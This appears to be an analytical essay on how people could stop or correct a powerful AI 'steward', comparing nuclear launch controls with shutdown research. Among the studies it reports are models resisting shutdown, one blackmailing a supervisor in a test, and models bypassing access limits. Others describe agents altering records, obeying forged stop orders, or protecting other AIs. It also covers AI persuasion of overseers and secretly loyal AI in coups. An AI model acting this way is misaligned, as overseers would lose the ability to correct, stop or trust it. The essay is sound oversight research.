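For a steward, the nearest equivalent of a permissive action link (PAL) would be a lock on its power to keep governing. The steward would keep its powers only while the key holders kept renewing them, so silence from the key holders would stop it. In the Soviet Perimeter system, by contrast, silence from the leadership moved the system closer to a launch.

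*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) describes a chip that stops unless its licence is renewed, because an "off" signal may never reach a chip that somebody has hidden, shielded and disconnected from the internet. Each security circuit generates a number that it uses only once, and the chip's owner sends that number to the licensing authority. If the authority returns a valid signed licence, the circuit adds to its stored allowance. Every operation uses up one unit of that allowance, and at zero the circuit halts the part of the chip it controls, even if nobody has found the chip.

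Renewal also means that if *r* out of *n* key holders must sign, any *n* − *r* + 1 of them can stop the steward by not signing. With five key holders, three can stop it if three signatures are required, and a single holder can stop it if all five are required.

People who are ill or out of reach now count towards a stop, so the main worry becomes that permission will lapse by accident. Suppose permission lasts three months and each of the five people has a 5 per cent chance of failing to sign a renewal they should sign. If three signatures are enough, the chance of an accidental lapse within ten years is about 4.5 per cent. If all five must sign, the chance of an accidental lapse in the first year is 64 per cent.

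Waiting for a three-month permission to expire is also a slow way to stop the steward. A key holder who becomes alarmed at a random moment will wait six weeks on average, so there must be a quick way to pause the steward as well.

The most developed proposal for expiring permission concerns an international agreement on AI chips. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes chips with a built-in processor that enforces rules agreed on by the participating states. Each version of the rules would expire after, for example, three months, and a chip without a newer version would lock down. All the "approvers", probably major states or groups of states, would have to sign any change to the rules, but a majority, or even a single approver, could extend the existing ones.

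The lower threshold for extensions is meant to prevent blackmail. If every renewal needed every signature, one state could demand concessions by threatening to let everybody's chips shut down. The threat would be especially strong from a state that had secretly removed the lock from its own chips. But if an extension needed only one signature, a state could secretly extend the old rules after all the states had agreed on stricter ones, and go on using the old rules in its own data centres. Requiring a majority makes this harder, although with three approvers, two could still collude against the third.

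Another option in the proposal is to accept the veto, on the grounds that AI research that affects everyone should continue only if every major party consents. This would be more tolerable if the veto applied to chips used for research but not to chips that run essential services.

If one signature were enough to extend a steward's permission, a single loyal key holder could keep the steward in power indefinitely. A safer compromise would let a minority extend the permission once, for perhaps thirty days, while the key holders settled their disagreement. Changing the steward's goals or adding to its powers would still require the higher threshold.

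### When people depend on the steward

The main objection to expiring permission is that a society might not survive a lapse. If a steward ran the power grid, the hospitals and the food supply, letting its permission expire could kill people. The key holders would know this and renew the permission even when they had serious doubts. One of them could also exploit the fear of a lapse by refusing to sign until the others gave in.

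Keeping fallback systems ready would reduce both problems. Suppose a stop would kill 1,000 people and letting a harmful steward continue would kill 10,000. Stopping the steward saves lives on average only if the chance that it is harmful is above 10 per cent (1,000 ÷ 10,000). If fallbacks cut the deaths from a stop to 50, that threshold would fall to 0.5 per cent, and the key holders could act on much weaker evidence.

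Critch and Krueger treat shutdown as one kind of "handoff", a transfer of control from an AI to people or to another AI. They compare it to a company that documents a vital employee's work so that others can take over if she falls ill. They point out that when a company becomes too big to fail, the government has no replacement ready and has to tolerate the company even when it works badly.

There is little evidence on how to hand over control of something as large as a power grid. Critch and Krueger found few general methods for AI handoffs. One system they describe passed decisions between software and a group of researchers at the University of Southern California for six months, but the decisions were about scheduling meetings and ordering meals. They also warn that a method for returning control of a car to its driver might not work for returning control of an air traffic system to its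 controllers, who would have to coordinate with one another as well as with the machine.

ControlAI's *An AI 'Kill Switch'* suggests a practice shutdown of all advanced AI services for five minutes every six months, with penalties for companies that do not take part. Such a short drill would reveal a hospital with no backup, but not one whose generator runs out of fuel after a day, or a control room whose staff can run the grid without AI for an hour but not for a week. Longer drills in one region at a time would give the key holders a better estimate of the damage a real stop would do.

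The lapse could also happen in stages. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes chips that may keep working at reduced capacity after their licence expires. The international chip agreement might likewise fall back on restrictive baseline rules when its current rules expired, although its designers expect this to be very hard to build into early versions. A steward might lose the power to make new policy on the first day but go on balancing the grid for a week while human operators took over. If it was doing harm through the grid, a week would be too long, and the key holders would need to be able to cut it off at once, with more votes than an ordinary pause requires.

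Fallbacks are expensive, and a legislature that has seen the steward perform well for ten years will be tempted to cut them. Rost expects legislatures to hand more and more functions to a successful steward, each by a proper democratic vote. Each transfer makes stopping the steward more disruptive unless a fallback comes with it. The law could require the fallback to run each new function unaided for a trial period before the steward takes it over, and to repeat the trial every few years.

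Some functions may have no adequate fallback. If a steward could design treatments during a fast-moving epidemic and human scientists could not keep up, people would die if it were stopped, however well the scientists had prepared. Critch and Krueger see the danger that shutdown powers will be abused as a general argument against building AI systems whose sudden shutdown would cause widespread harm. A legislature that handed over such a function anyway would probably keep renewing the steward's permission, whatever it suspected about the steward.

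## What changes when the thing controlled can think and act

A valid order stops a steward only if the steward obeys it or cannot prevent it from taking effect. Nuclear planners never faced that condition. A superintelligent steward might study its lock, argue with its guards or choose what the president hears about an attack, none of which a warhead can do.

### The shutdown problem

Thornley (2024), in *The Shutdown Problem*, asks how to design an AI agent that shuts down when someone presses its shutdown button, does not try to prevent or cause the pressing, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. Some existing systems pass easily. MuZero, a game-playing program from Google DeepMind, does not know that people can switch it off and could not stop them. The problem arises with agents that know about the button and can affect it. (When Thornley writes that an agent "wants" something,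 he means only that it acts as if it did.)

Almost any goal is easier to reach while the agent is running, and this includes good goals. A steward that cared only about preventing epidemics would prevent fewer of them once it was off. Thornley proves three theorems about such agents:

1. An agent that prefers its button to stay unpressed will try to prevent the pressing if it can. An agent that prefers to be shut down will try to get the button pressed.
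2. An agent that discriminates between outcomes well enough to be useful will usually have a preference one way or the other.
3. A patient agent will give up something now in order to influence the button later, and the more patient it is, the more it will give up.

The logic of the first theorem is simplest for an agent that weighs outcomes by their probability. Let *g* be the chance that someone presses the button if the agent leaves it alone, and *f* the lower chance if the agent interferes. Let *U* be the value the agent puts on continuing and *P* the value it puts on being shut down. Then

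gain from interfering = (*g* − *f*) × (*U* − *P*)

Suppose an agent that looks for facts expects to find 100 more if it keeps running, and it can cut its chance of being shut down from 10 to 2 per cent by interfering. Interfering gains it 8 facts on average, so it will interfere if doing so makes it miss fewer than 8. Thornley's proof covers a wider class of agents.

For the second theorem, he imagines that the same agent might find 0 to 5 facts in either a short run or a long one, which makes 36 pairs of one short run and one long run. If the agent is indifferent between 4 facts in a short run and 3 in a long one, it must prefer 5 in a short run to 3 in a long one, because it likes 5 better than 4. With consistent preferences it can be indifferent in at most 6 of the 36 pairs, so in at least 30 it has a reason to care when it is shut down. Under the third theorem, an agent that would rather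 find 101 facts in the next period than 50 in this one will forgo the 50 to prevent a shutdown in between.

The theorems show that usefulness and obedience conflict under certain assumptions, but not that any real system meets them. One assumption is that the agent has no aversion to tampering with the button for its own sake, so the obvious remedy is to train it to have one. Thornley doubts that this would give much assurance. The agent might learn to avoid only the kinds of tampering its trainers thought of, or its aversion might not stop it when the stakes were unusually high. Nobody can yet inspect a trained system well enough to rule out either possibility.

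Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, thinks the theorems leave out an important factor, the effect of asking an AI to shut down. His dog would rather eat what it finds on a walk, but drops it when told to. A shutdown request is likewise new evidence that continuing could do serious harm, so an AI that cares at all about what people want may then prefer to stop, even if it would otherwise have preferred to continue. Thornley's result applies after such a request only if the AI is badly confused about human wishes or largely indifferent to them, and Thorstad wants an argument for that assumption.

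This is a good reply for an AI that knows less than the people giving the order. It is weaker for a superintelligent steward, which might conclude that the key holders had made a mistake. Their request would then be weak evidence that continuing was dangerous, and the steward would have to give weight to the request itself, as a soldier may obey an order he thinks unwise.

Another remedy is to train agents to have no preference between running for a longer or shorter time. Carissa Cullen and colleagues did this in 2026 with simple agents that collect coins on a grid and can extend the game by pressing a button. The trained agents chose roughly at random whether to extend it, and collected coins efficiently either way. Thorstad objects that they would still choose at random if the longer game held a thousand times as many coins. A steward trained like this might not protect itself against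 an ordinary power cut.

### How current models respond to a stop order

In a 2025 test, Anthropic gave its model Claude 4 fictional emails implying that a supervisor was having an affair and planned to shut the model down at 5 p.m. Claude threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown. Anthropic has since reported substantial progress on that test.

Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues ran a simpler experiment, which Thorstad examines. They gave thirteen models a list of maths problems and warned them partway through that requesting the next problem would run a script to shut them down. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, avoided the shutdown and answered further problems in 88 to 95 per cent of trials. An instruction to allow the shutdown reduced the rate to 2 per cent for o3 and zero for GPT-5, but only to 72 per cent for Grok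 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 2 per cent when the instruction said shutdown took priority over everything else.

Critics reply that the models had received two conflicting instructions and followed the first. When Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind told three leading models exactly how to let the shutdown happen, by requesting the next problem, the resistance disappeared. It also disappeared when they told the models that a more capable system would replace them. Thorstad adds that the experiment used a single task with nothing important at stake, and that most of the persistent resistance came from one model. The critics are probably right that the models had no settled wish to survive. But their result is less reassuring about an override, because key holders in an emergency may well issue a hasty order that conflicts with earlier ones.

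In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) removed some of the ambiguity. They inserted stop orders into recordings of AI agents doing software work and gave each model a way to check whether the order carried the trusted operator's digital signature. They ran 63,000 tests, covering seven models, 150 tasks, six wordings of the order and ten insertion points in each recording. The models failed to comply 0.8 per cent of the time on one set of standard tasks, 3.6 per cent on another and 1.4 per cent in recordings of real developers at work.

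The researchers also ran tests without the signature check and planted 32 forged stop orders per model in files and query results that the model read while working. The table gives the results for the set of tasks with the most non-compliance.

| Model | Genuine orders not followed, with signature check | Genuine orders not followed, without it | Forged orders obeyed, without it |
|---|---|---|---|
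| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

This is the always/never dilemma in a new setting. Without a signature to check, Gemini obeyed nearly every genuine order but also most of the forgeries, while Qwen ignored every forgery and almost half of the genuine orders. A steward will need something like the codes that launch crews use to authenticate messages, or anyone who can put text in its input may be able to stop it.

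Authentication did not ensure compliance, however. In the developers' recordings, 61 per cent of the non-compliant responses came after the model had verified that the signature was genuine. Some responses stated a preference for finishing the job first. On the standard tasks, most of the non-compliant models issued their next command without refusing or requesting a delay, so key holders who waited for a refusal would have missed the non-compliance.

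### Working around limits, and working badly

A key holder will often correct a steward by taking away some of its powers, so it matters how an AI treats restrictions as well as stop orders. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude exploited a software flaw, submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have, and got around limits on its access to data or on one of its tools. Some of the websites belonged to American government agencies. Anthropic judged the effects minimal and the behaviour much less serious than security incidents it had reported in July and September. It nevertheless cut off live web access for its internal evaluations, according to *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026).

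None of these cases involved resistance to shutdown. But people could not reliably correct a steward that treated a new limit as just another obstacle to its task, even if it always stopped when told to.

An AI can also comply badly. Anthropic has collected case studies of AI agents that altered records, hid a code change or mislabelled a transcript.

Concealment like this could harm an override more than refusal would, because key holders can see a refusal and respond to it. If they asked a steward to help build a better shutdown mechanism and it quietly did a poor job, they might rely on the flawed mechanism for years.

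None of this shows that a superintelligent steward would fight its key holders. When models in the *ShutdownMod* tests gave a reason for carrying on, it was usually an unfinished task or doubt about the order, though that may not have been the real reason. Better training might make later systems more obedient, but they might also be better at hiding disobedience. Tests on weaker systems cannot show which effect will be larger.

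Good results are hard to interpret, because a model may behave better when it recognises a test. Biyani and colleagues had two other AI models estimate how likely each transcript was to come from an evaluation. The estimates averaged about 0.95 and 0.98 for the standard tasks and 0.79 for the developers' recordings. The tests also begin only when the order arrives, and Biyani and colleagues acknowledge that an agent that talked its operator out of ever giving the order would get a perfect score.

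The experiments do show that obedience to a valid order is not automatic and can depend on the wording and the task. Even a low rate of non-compliance matters if many copies of a steward are running. With 10,000 copies and a rate of 0.3 per cent, about 30 would carry on after a genuine order to stop.

### False alarms and false calm

The key holders have to know that something is wrong before they can give any order. Nuclear warning systems have given false reports of an attack several times. In two of the best-known cases, 1979 and 1983, people recognised the error in time.

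On November 9, 1979, screens at the American air defence headquarters in Colorado and at other command posts showed a large Soviet missile attack because a training scenario had got into the live warning system. Fighters took off, and the president's emergency command aircraft took off without him. Within minutes, officers checked the satellites and radars directly, which had detected nothing.

On September 26, 1983, Soviet satellites mistook sunlight reflected from high clouds for the flames of rocket engines and reported the launch of one American missile, then four more. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, reported the warning as a false alarm because he thought a real attack would involve far more than five missiles, he did not fully trust the new satellites, and the ground radars did not confirm the launches.

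Both recoveries depended on the error being accidental. An attack of five missiles looked implausible because nobody had chosen the number to convince a Soviet officer. The radars did not confirm the satellite warning because sunlight on clouds does not affect radar. A steward that meant to mislead Petrov would have shown him an attack of a believable size, and if it also ran the radars, it would have made them show the same attack.

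A steward with something to hide would also be more likely to report falsely that all is well than to raise a false alarm. The officers in 1979 checked because their screens showed a catastrophe, but few people ask for the raw data behind a report that everything is fine. Key holders would therefore have to check reassuring reports routinely, on dates the steward could not predict.

Conitzer writes in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* that leaving the decision to people assumes they can judge whether the AI should be shut down and will act on that judgement even while they are benefiting from the AI. An essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Can't we just unplug it?*, lists six properties that make a system hard to turn off: speed, harm that nobody perceives, no single point of failure, people's dependence on the system, an ability to defend itself, and an ability to spread. A system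 with enough of any one of these is hard to turn off. People may know how powerful a system is and still see no reason to stop it if they don't perceive the harm it does.

Rost points out that a superintelligent AI could anticipate and shape the measures by which people judge it. Suppose a legislature judges an AI steward by average hospital waiting time. The steward could lower the average by steering the most difficult patients towards other services, without publishing a false number. Inspectors who visited hospitals unannounced and kept their own records could catch this.

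Rost sees a deeper problem that inspectors could not solve. Somebody has to understand how the whole system has changed to know whether waiting times still measure what people care about, and the steward may be the only one who understands this. He suggests that a steward's powers may have to be limited to matters where people can judge the results themselves. For example, anyone can tell whether the electricity is on, but it is much harder to tell whether a steward prevented a war or predicted one that was never going to happen.

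### One voice that reaches every key holder

The common-cause calculation for launch crews showed that a second person adds little protection when both people have the same reason to go wrong. Nuclear forces can limit shared reasons by putting crews in separate bunkers. Separation helps much less if every key holder reads the same AI steward's reports and can hear its arguments.

Import AI (2025), a newsletter on AI research, discussed a study which found that language models persuaded people better than human persuaders who had an incentive to succeed. The models in that study were far weaker than a superintelligent steward would be. The AI agent failures in Anthropic's case studies also include a model steering a human coworker. Neither finding shows that an AI could talk an experienced judge or minister out of a stop order. But a steward would know its key holders well, could suit its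 argument to each of them, and would have years to try.

The longer a steward works with the same key holders, the more chances it has to win them over. Suppose, using invented figures, that it has a 1 in 100 chance each week of permanently winning over any given key holder. After a year the chance is 1 − 0.99⁵², or about 41 per cent. If a stop needs three votes out of five, the steward can't be stopped once it has won over three people, and the chance of that happening within a year is about 1 in 3. This assumes it persuades each of them independently, but an argument that worked on one would probably work on others, and they might pass it on among themselves.

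The key holders' other advisers may not be independent either. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, warn that when important institutions rely on the same AI models, their failures may become correlated. Five key holders who each asked a personal AI assistant about the steward might all get the same answer if the assistants ran on the same model or on the steward itself.

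Forbidding all contact between the key holders and the steward would go too far, because the steward may have a good reason not to be stopped, and the key holders need to hear it. Each key holder could record a provisional vote in private, read the steward's written case, and then explain any change of mind in writing. If four of the five changed their votes after reading the same page, an outside reviewer could examine that page. Some key holders could also agree not to use the steward in their daily work, like the contact in Hastings-Woodhouse's plan who never deals with the model. These rules would not stop a steward from influencing the public, who may elect the key holders or the people who appoint them.

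### Would a steward guard its own lock?

Rost sees three main ways a superintelligent AI might come to accept correction. It might want to, but building such an AI means solving the alignment problem, which is much of the reason for having an override. Its constraints might hold however capable it was, but nobody has demonstrated such constraints. Or it might lack the ability to get around them, which contradicts the assumption that it is superintelligent. He also allows for a fourth way, in which the AI concludes for itself that keeping people's trust helps it govern well, though he is unsure whether this really differs from the first.

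He dismisses the third possibility too quickly. Sienicki and Sienicki treat intelligence and access as separate conditions for a catastrophe. A brilliant steward with no connection to the office that renews its licence would have to work through people to influence that office. This makes influence harder but not impossible. Conitzer notes that an AI restricted to text messages might still persuade someone to change its computer system.

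Human rulers have accepted correction, but for reasons that may not carry over to AI. Cincinnatus became dictator of Rome in 458 BC, ended the military crisis in sixteen days and resigned. Rost attributes the dictatorship's success as an institution to three conditions: a dictator was not much more capable than other Romans, he shared their norms, and he would have suffered for staying on. All three depended on others being able to watch and punish him.

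Rost concludes more broadly that checks on power weaken together when they rest on the same ability. With a central bank, one check can make up for another. The bank may explain its reasoning badly, but legislators can still question its governor and see whether it has met its inflation target, and governments can appoint somebody else. If overseers can no longer judge an AI's performance, they cannot assess its explanations, question it usefully or know when to penalise it. Adding another committee does not help if its members understand no more than the previous committee did.

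One hopeful reply is that an aligned steward could help maintain its own lock, which a warhead cannot do. Nate Soares and colleagues, who framed the shutdown problem in 2015, defined a "corrigible" AI along these lines. It tolerates attempts to alter it or turn it off, does not manipulate or deceive its programmers, tends to repair safety measures such as a broken shutdown button, and preserves people's ability to correct it as it changes. Such a steward might have reported the code of eight zeros on the day somebody set it. It could also warn the legislature that a hospital's backup generator no longer worked, or that two key holders had begun to rely too heavily on the steward.

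It is hard to tell such a steward from one that only appears helpful, because a hidden fault in the shutdown system might not show until somebody tried to use it. A partial solution is for engineers to check any fault the steward reports. A report of no faults gives them nothing to check, so key holders can safely use the steward's help to find problems but should never accept its word that none remain.

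Rost suggests that several AI systems with different objectives might restrain one another, but research published in April 2026 from Berkeley and Santa Cruz gives reason for caution. Toback, in *I'm Sorry Hal, I Can't Say That*, reports that the researchers put seven advanced models in fictional situations where following an order would shut down another AI, and found that models disobeyed in order to protect it. An AI appointed to switch off the steward might fail in the same way, so the override should not require its key.

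Conitzer considers giving an AI the primary goal of being shut down and the secondary goal of doing useful work. Its designers would put an off switch behind a barrier weak enough that any dangerous ability would let the AI reach the switch. An AI that became more capable than expected would turn itself off. He compares this to a tripwire that the AI aims to trigger, but warns that such an AI might cause damage to get itself shut down, and that its owners might respond to each shutdown by making the switch harder to reach. The idea suits a system meant to stay below a certain level of ability. A superintelligent steward would have the dangerous abilities from the start, so it would switch itself off immediately.

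An override therefore seems to work least well where people would need it most, against a hostile steward that can defeat it. People would still need it when a steward that accepts correction misunderstands a law or pursues a policy that voters have come to reject, and in those cases it works. It may also work against a badly flawed steward that lacks the access or skill to resist, particularly in the steward's first years, before it has run the key holders' communications or learned how each of them thinks.

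The override is thus likely to be most reliable early on, when the key holders have the least evidence about whether to use it. If they wait for proof of bad intentions, they may get it only after the steward can refuse. It would be safer to increase the steward's powers only after a recent, successful stop each time, checked by people at the machines themselves, and to withhold the increase if the stop failed for any reason.

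## Who may alter an AI that others depend on

If a steward obeys valid orders, the people who can give those orders become the main danger, and the danger depends on what they may order. A nuclear code lets its holder release a weapon but not change its design. The power to correct a steward is more like the power to redesign a weapon while it is in service, because whoever can change the steward's goals decides what it does from then on.

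### Why correction is worth more than dissolution

If an AI steward ran a country's tax offices, power grid and border checks, a faction that could only dissolve it could halt all three, while a faction that could correct it could have it use the tax offices to audit the faction's opponents.

| | Launch code | Power to dissolve | Power to correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the holder can do | Release a weapon of fixed design | End the steward's services | Choose what the steward does next |
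| When others notice | Almost at once | Within hours, as services stop | Perhaps never, if the change is small |
| Whether others can undo it | No | Only by restoring or replacing the steward | Only while they still control the override |

The bottom right cell is the most worrying. A faction that got one change through could direct the steward to ignore the other key holders' next order, or to quietly delay renewing their credentials. Dissolution doesn't let a faction extend its control this way, because it leaves no steward to direct.

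A sudden dissolution could do more immediate harm than a correction. If the power grid failed, people would die within days, whereas a biased tax audit might only ruin some businesses. But correction is the more dangerous power to hold because it is much more tempting to abuse. Far more people would gain from controlling the tax office than from a blackout.

### Threatening to dissolve

One objection is that a key holder could get the same results by threatening to dissolve the steward unless others did as he asked. Critch and Krueger worried about this kind of extortion. How much he could extract depends on how much people need the steward and whether they believe him. If dissolving the steward would do 1,000 units of damage and people see a 10 per cent chance that he will do it, they should be willing to give up as much as 100 units to prevent it. If fallback systems cut the damage to 50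 units, they should be willing to give up only 5.

A dispute at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, supports the objection. A nonprofit board controlled the company, and investors had no right to overrule it. On November 17, 2023, the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it, but gave few details. Microsoft, the largest investor, offered jobs to Altman and any staff who followed him. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave. Within five days the company had agreed to take Altman back, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him lost their seats.

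OpenAI's board had the authority to dismiss Altman. A law firm that reviewed the episode for the new board concluded in March 2024 that the old board had acted within its discretion, but that Altman's conduct had not required his removal. Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, later said that Altman had withheld information from the board for years. Many employees thought the board had put the company at risk without explaining why. They also had money at stake, since a planned share sale valued OpenAI at about $86 billion.

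In effect the staff threatened to dissolve the company, and everyone believed them because Microsoft's offer meant they would lose little by leaving. A rich country with its own backup systems could likewise threaten to dissolve a shared steward, to the detriment of poorer countries that had none. So the objection is right where people depend on the steward unequally. It would help to build fallbacks first for those who would suffer most, and to require several votes to dissolve the steward.

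Even a successful threat gives less control than the power to correct. The OpenAI employees had to make their demand in public, where others could judge it. They could get only what the board could grant, and would have needed another threat to get more. The exception would be a steward that gave in to threats against itself. A key holder could then privately threaten to dissolve it unless it favoured him, which would turn the power to dissolve into a power to correct. A steward should therefore report any such demand to all the key holders and change nothing in response.

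OpenAI's directors could dismiss the chief executive but could not keep the company running afterwards. Even when key holders have good reasons to order a stop, they first need to be able to publish those reasons and to have enough people willing to carry on the work.

### Keys shared between states

If a steward served several countries, each would want some say over it. Foreign users of Anthropic's models had no such say in June 2026. *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* (Hendrix, 2026) discusses a US government directive to halt foreign use of two of those models, Mythos and Fable. According to Masnick (2026), a jailbreak, which is a way around a model's safeguards, prompted the directive, and Anthropic shut down access to both models. Both were new, so probably few people relied on them yet. More people would rely on a steward that had run foreign hospitals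 for ten years.

The nearest nuclear precedents come from NATO. Between 1958 and 1963 the United States supplied Britain with 60 Thor missiles. The Royal Air Force operated the missiles, and the United States kept custody of the warheads. A British officer's key controlled the launch, and an American officer's key armed the warhead. The two governments had agreed to decide jointly on any launch, so either could block one. But each had other nuclear weapons it could use without the other's consent, so the dual key did not let either stop the other from going to war.

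NATO's present arrangement is less equal. Outside analysts estimate that the United States keeps about 100 nuclear bombs at bases in Belgium, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands and Turkey. American forces guard the bombs and control the codes, and some hosts train their own pilots to drop them. NATO says a nuclear mission would need approval from its Nuclear Planning Group, which includes every member except France, and authorisation from the American president and the British prime minister. A host government could refuse to let its aircraft fly, but the United States can still use its other nuclear forces alone. In June 2025 Britain said it would join the mission by buying twelve F-35A aircraft, which can carry the American bombs.

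The Multilateral Force was a more ambitious plan, and it failed. American officials proposed it in 1960, partly to give West Germany a share in nuclear defence without a German bomb. By 1963 the plan was for 25 ships carrying 200 Polaris missiles, which the participating countries would own jointly and man with crews drawn from several navies. An American destroyer sailed with a mixed crew to show that such crews could work together.

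Nobody could settle who would give the order to fire the missiles of NATO's proposed Multilateral Force, a jointly owned nuclear fleet. Giving every participant a veto might make an enemy doubt that the fleet would ever launch, while majority rule might take the United States into a nuclear war it had voted against. The United States meant to keep its own veto, so critics questioned what the allies would gain for their money. France opposed the plan, Britain was unenthusiastic, and the Soviet Union objected to any German role. President Johnson stopped pressing for it at the end of 1964. The Nuclear Planning Group, which began work a few years later, gave the allies a way to consult on nuclear policy without shared ownership of the weapons.

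| Arrangement | Who could block a launch | Who could act alone | Who could redesign the warheads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thor in Britain | Either government | Neither, with these missiles | United States |
| NATO sharing today | The American president, or a host for its own aircraft | United States, with its other forces | United States |
| Multilateral Force, as planned | United States; the other vetoes were never settled | Nobody, with these missiles | United States |

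None of these arrangements comes close to shared world authority, because the members were allies against a common enemy that held no key. A steward with worldwide powers would need rivals such as the United States and China among its key holders, and they would have much more reason than allies to block each other.

The last column matters even more for a steward. American laboratories designed the B61-12, the new model that recently replaced the older American bombs in Europe. The host countries could accept this because the replacement was still a bomb. But if one country trained every new version of a steward, the others could hold a veto over its use and still have no say in how it changed. Their engineers would have to examine each new version, and nobody should be able to install one without signatures from several states. Requiring those signatures could leave a known fault unrepaired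 while the states argued, so each state should at least be able to pause the steward on its own territory.

### Many hands

Even a president with sole authority needs other people to carry out a launch order, and some of them might refuse. A coup similarly needs soldiers to surround the parliament and officials to turn up for work the next morning, and they might refuse too. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that advanced AI could remove this check by doing the work of people who might refuse.

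Replacing people with copies of one AI model could make an unlawful order much more likely to succeed. Suppose the order needs the help of 100 people, each with an independent 5 per cent chance of refusing. The chance that all of them comply is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6 per cent. If 100 copies of one AI model replace them, with the same 5 per cent chance of refusing, the copies will tend to decide alike, so the order succeeds about 95 per cent of the time.

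Soldiers' decisions are not fully independent, because soldiers often obey when they see others obeying. A coup also doesn't always need everyone's help. Forethought points out that some have succeeded with just a few battalions, when these could keep the rest of the army from intervening. An AI that refused unlawful orders every time would be a better safeguard than 100 hesitant people. But somebody with the power to correct it could make every copy stop refusing at once, which nobody can do to 100 people.

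In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. That rules out a machine that decides for itself, but it does not preserve the safeguard of needing many people to carry out a launch, because a president who gives an order to fully automated launch centres is still a human in control.

Forethought describes three ways in which AI could help a small group seize power:

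- Leaders could replace staff with AI systems that are openly loyal to them. A head of state might insist, as commander in chief, that military robots obey his orders, and engineers might never settle what the robots should do when an order is illegal.
- Somebody could train an AI to be secretly loyal. A company's chief executive could have one generation of systems build the same loyalty into the next, until an army bought them.
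- A few people could keep the most capable systems to themselves and use them to plan strategy, design weapons or break into military computers.

The worst misuse of the power to correct the steward is to plant a secret loyalty in it, because the key holder who did so could still have its help long after losing his key. Auditors might miss the loyalty if their tools were weaker than the company's or if the company withheld the training data.

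The proposed remedies cover developers and governments. Developers would train AI systems to follow the law and to refuse to help with coups or with inserting hidden loyalties. Outsiders would audit the systems, and security measures would apply to senior executives as well as junior staff. Several independent groups would have access to the best capabilities. Governments would buy military AI from more than one supplier, and no single person would direct enough of it to stage a coup.

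Some of these remedies have drawbacks. Giving more groups access to a system that can break into military computers makes it harder for one group to dominate, but it also gives criminals more places to steal the system from. Using several suppliers adds little protection if they all build on the same underlying model. An AI that judges orders for itself may refuse a lawful order in a war, and the three researchers accept that people may be reluctant to trust it with that judgement.

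They also concede that a powerful leader could remove many of the safeguards on the way to seizing power. They reply that one person could not remove some of them, such as limits on use that a supplier enforces technically, and that a leader may never try if no clear opportunity appears. This is plausible for a leader who is merely tempted, but less so for one who has already decided to seize power. The whole argument concerns AI that surpasses top human experts, and much of it assumes that governments and armies will use such systems widely.

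### Training an AI to refuse its maker

Anthropic has tried to write the many-hands check into its models. *Claude's Constitution*, which it published in January 2026 and uses directly in training, sets out the values and behaviour it wants from Claude. It tells Claude to think of itself as one of the many hands that illegitimate seizures of power have always needed. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, an essay in the California Law Review, quotes the central comparison. Just as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters, Claude should refuse to help concentrate power illegitimately, "even if the request comes from Anthropic itself".

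To judge legitimacy, Claude is supposed to consider whether people are gaining power by a fair process, whether courts, elections or a free press can still check them, and whether they are acting openly. These tests work well for an obvious coup but are much harder to apply in a constitutional crisis, when each side claims that the law supports it.

The constitution also tells Claude not to undermine legitimate human oversight. Claude may decline to take part in something it thinks is wrong, but it may not lie, sabotage the work or resist being shut down or retrained. If somebody stole the model, or if Anthropic's official processes engaged in extreme misconduct, Claude should stop helping and become passive. *Three ways to make Claude's constitution better*, a post on the forum LessWrong, says it is "extremely unclear" what behaviour to expect from Claude under illegitimate control.

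Passive refusal is a sensible compromise, since an AI that resisted every correction it thought illegitimate would also resist some legitimate ones. But a faction that controls the training can accept the refusal, retrain the model and ask again. An AI's refusal is therefore no substitute for control over who may change it, which has to come from the people and locks around the training process.

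Anthropic wrote its constitution for its general-access models and acknowledges that some specialised models do not fully fit it, so people outside the company cannot assume that a model built for an army would refuse in the same way. Training may also fail to produce the behaviour the constitution describes.

Critics writing for Lawfare ask who has the power to confer constitutional authority. In their view, a constitution limits rulers to protect the ruled, and they do not think Anthropic's document tries to do that. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, thinks it is far too early to make the text hard to amend, because it is at best a second draft and will need changes. Both points are fair, but they conflict. A text does little to restrain a company that can rewrite it, but making it hard for anyone to rewrite would preserve its early mistakes.

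### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026 Anthropic and the Pentagon went to court over limits on what Claude would do. Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security customers, but its contracts still ruled out lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) recounts how the dispute grew. In January Pete Hegseth, who heads what the administration now calls the Department of War, told his staff to put "any lawful use" language into AI contracts. On February 24 he gave Anthropic three days to accept the language, and the company refused. In early March he formally determined that Claude was a significant supply chain risk, and his department ordered it removed within 180 days.

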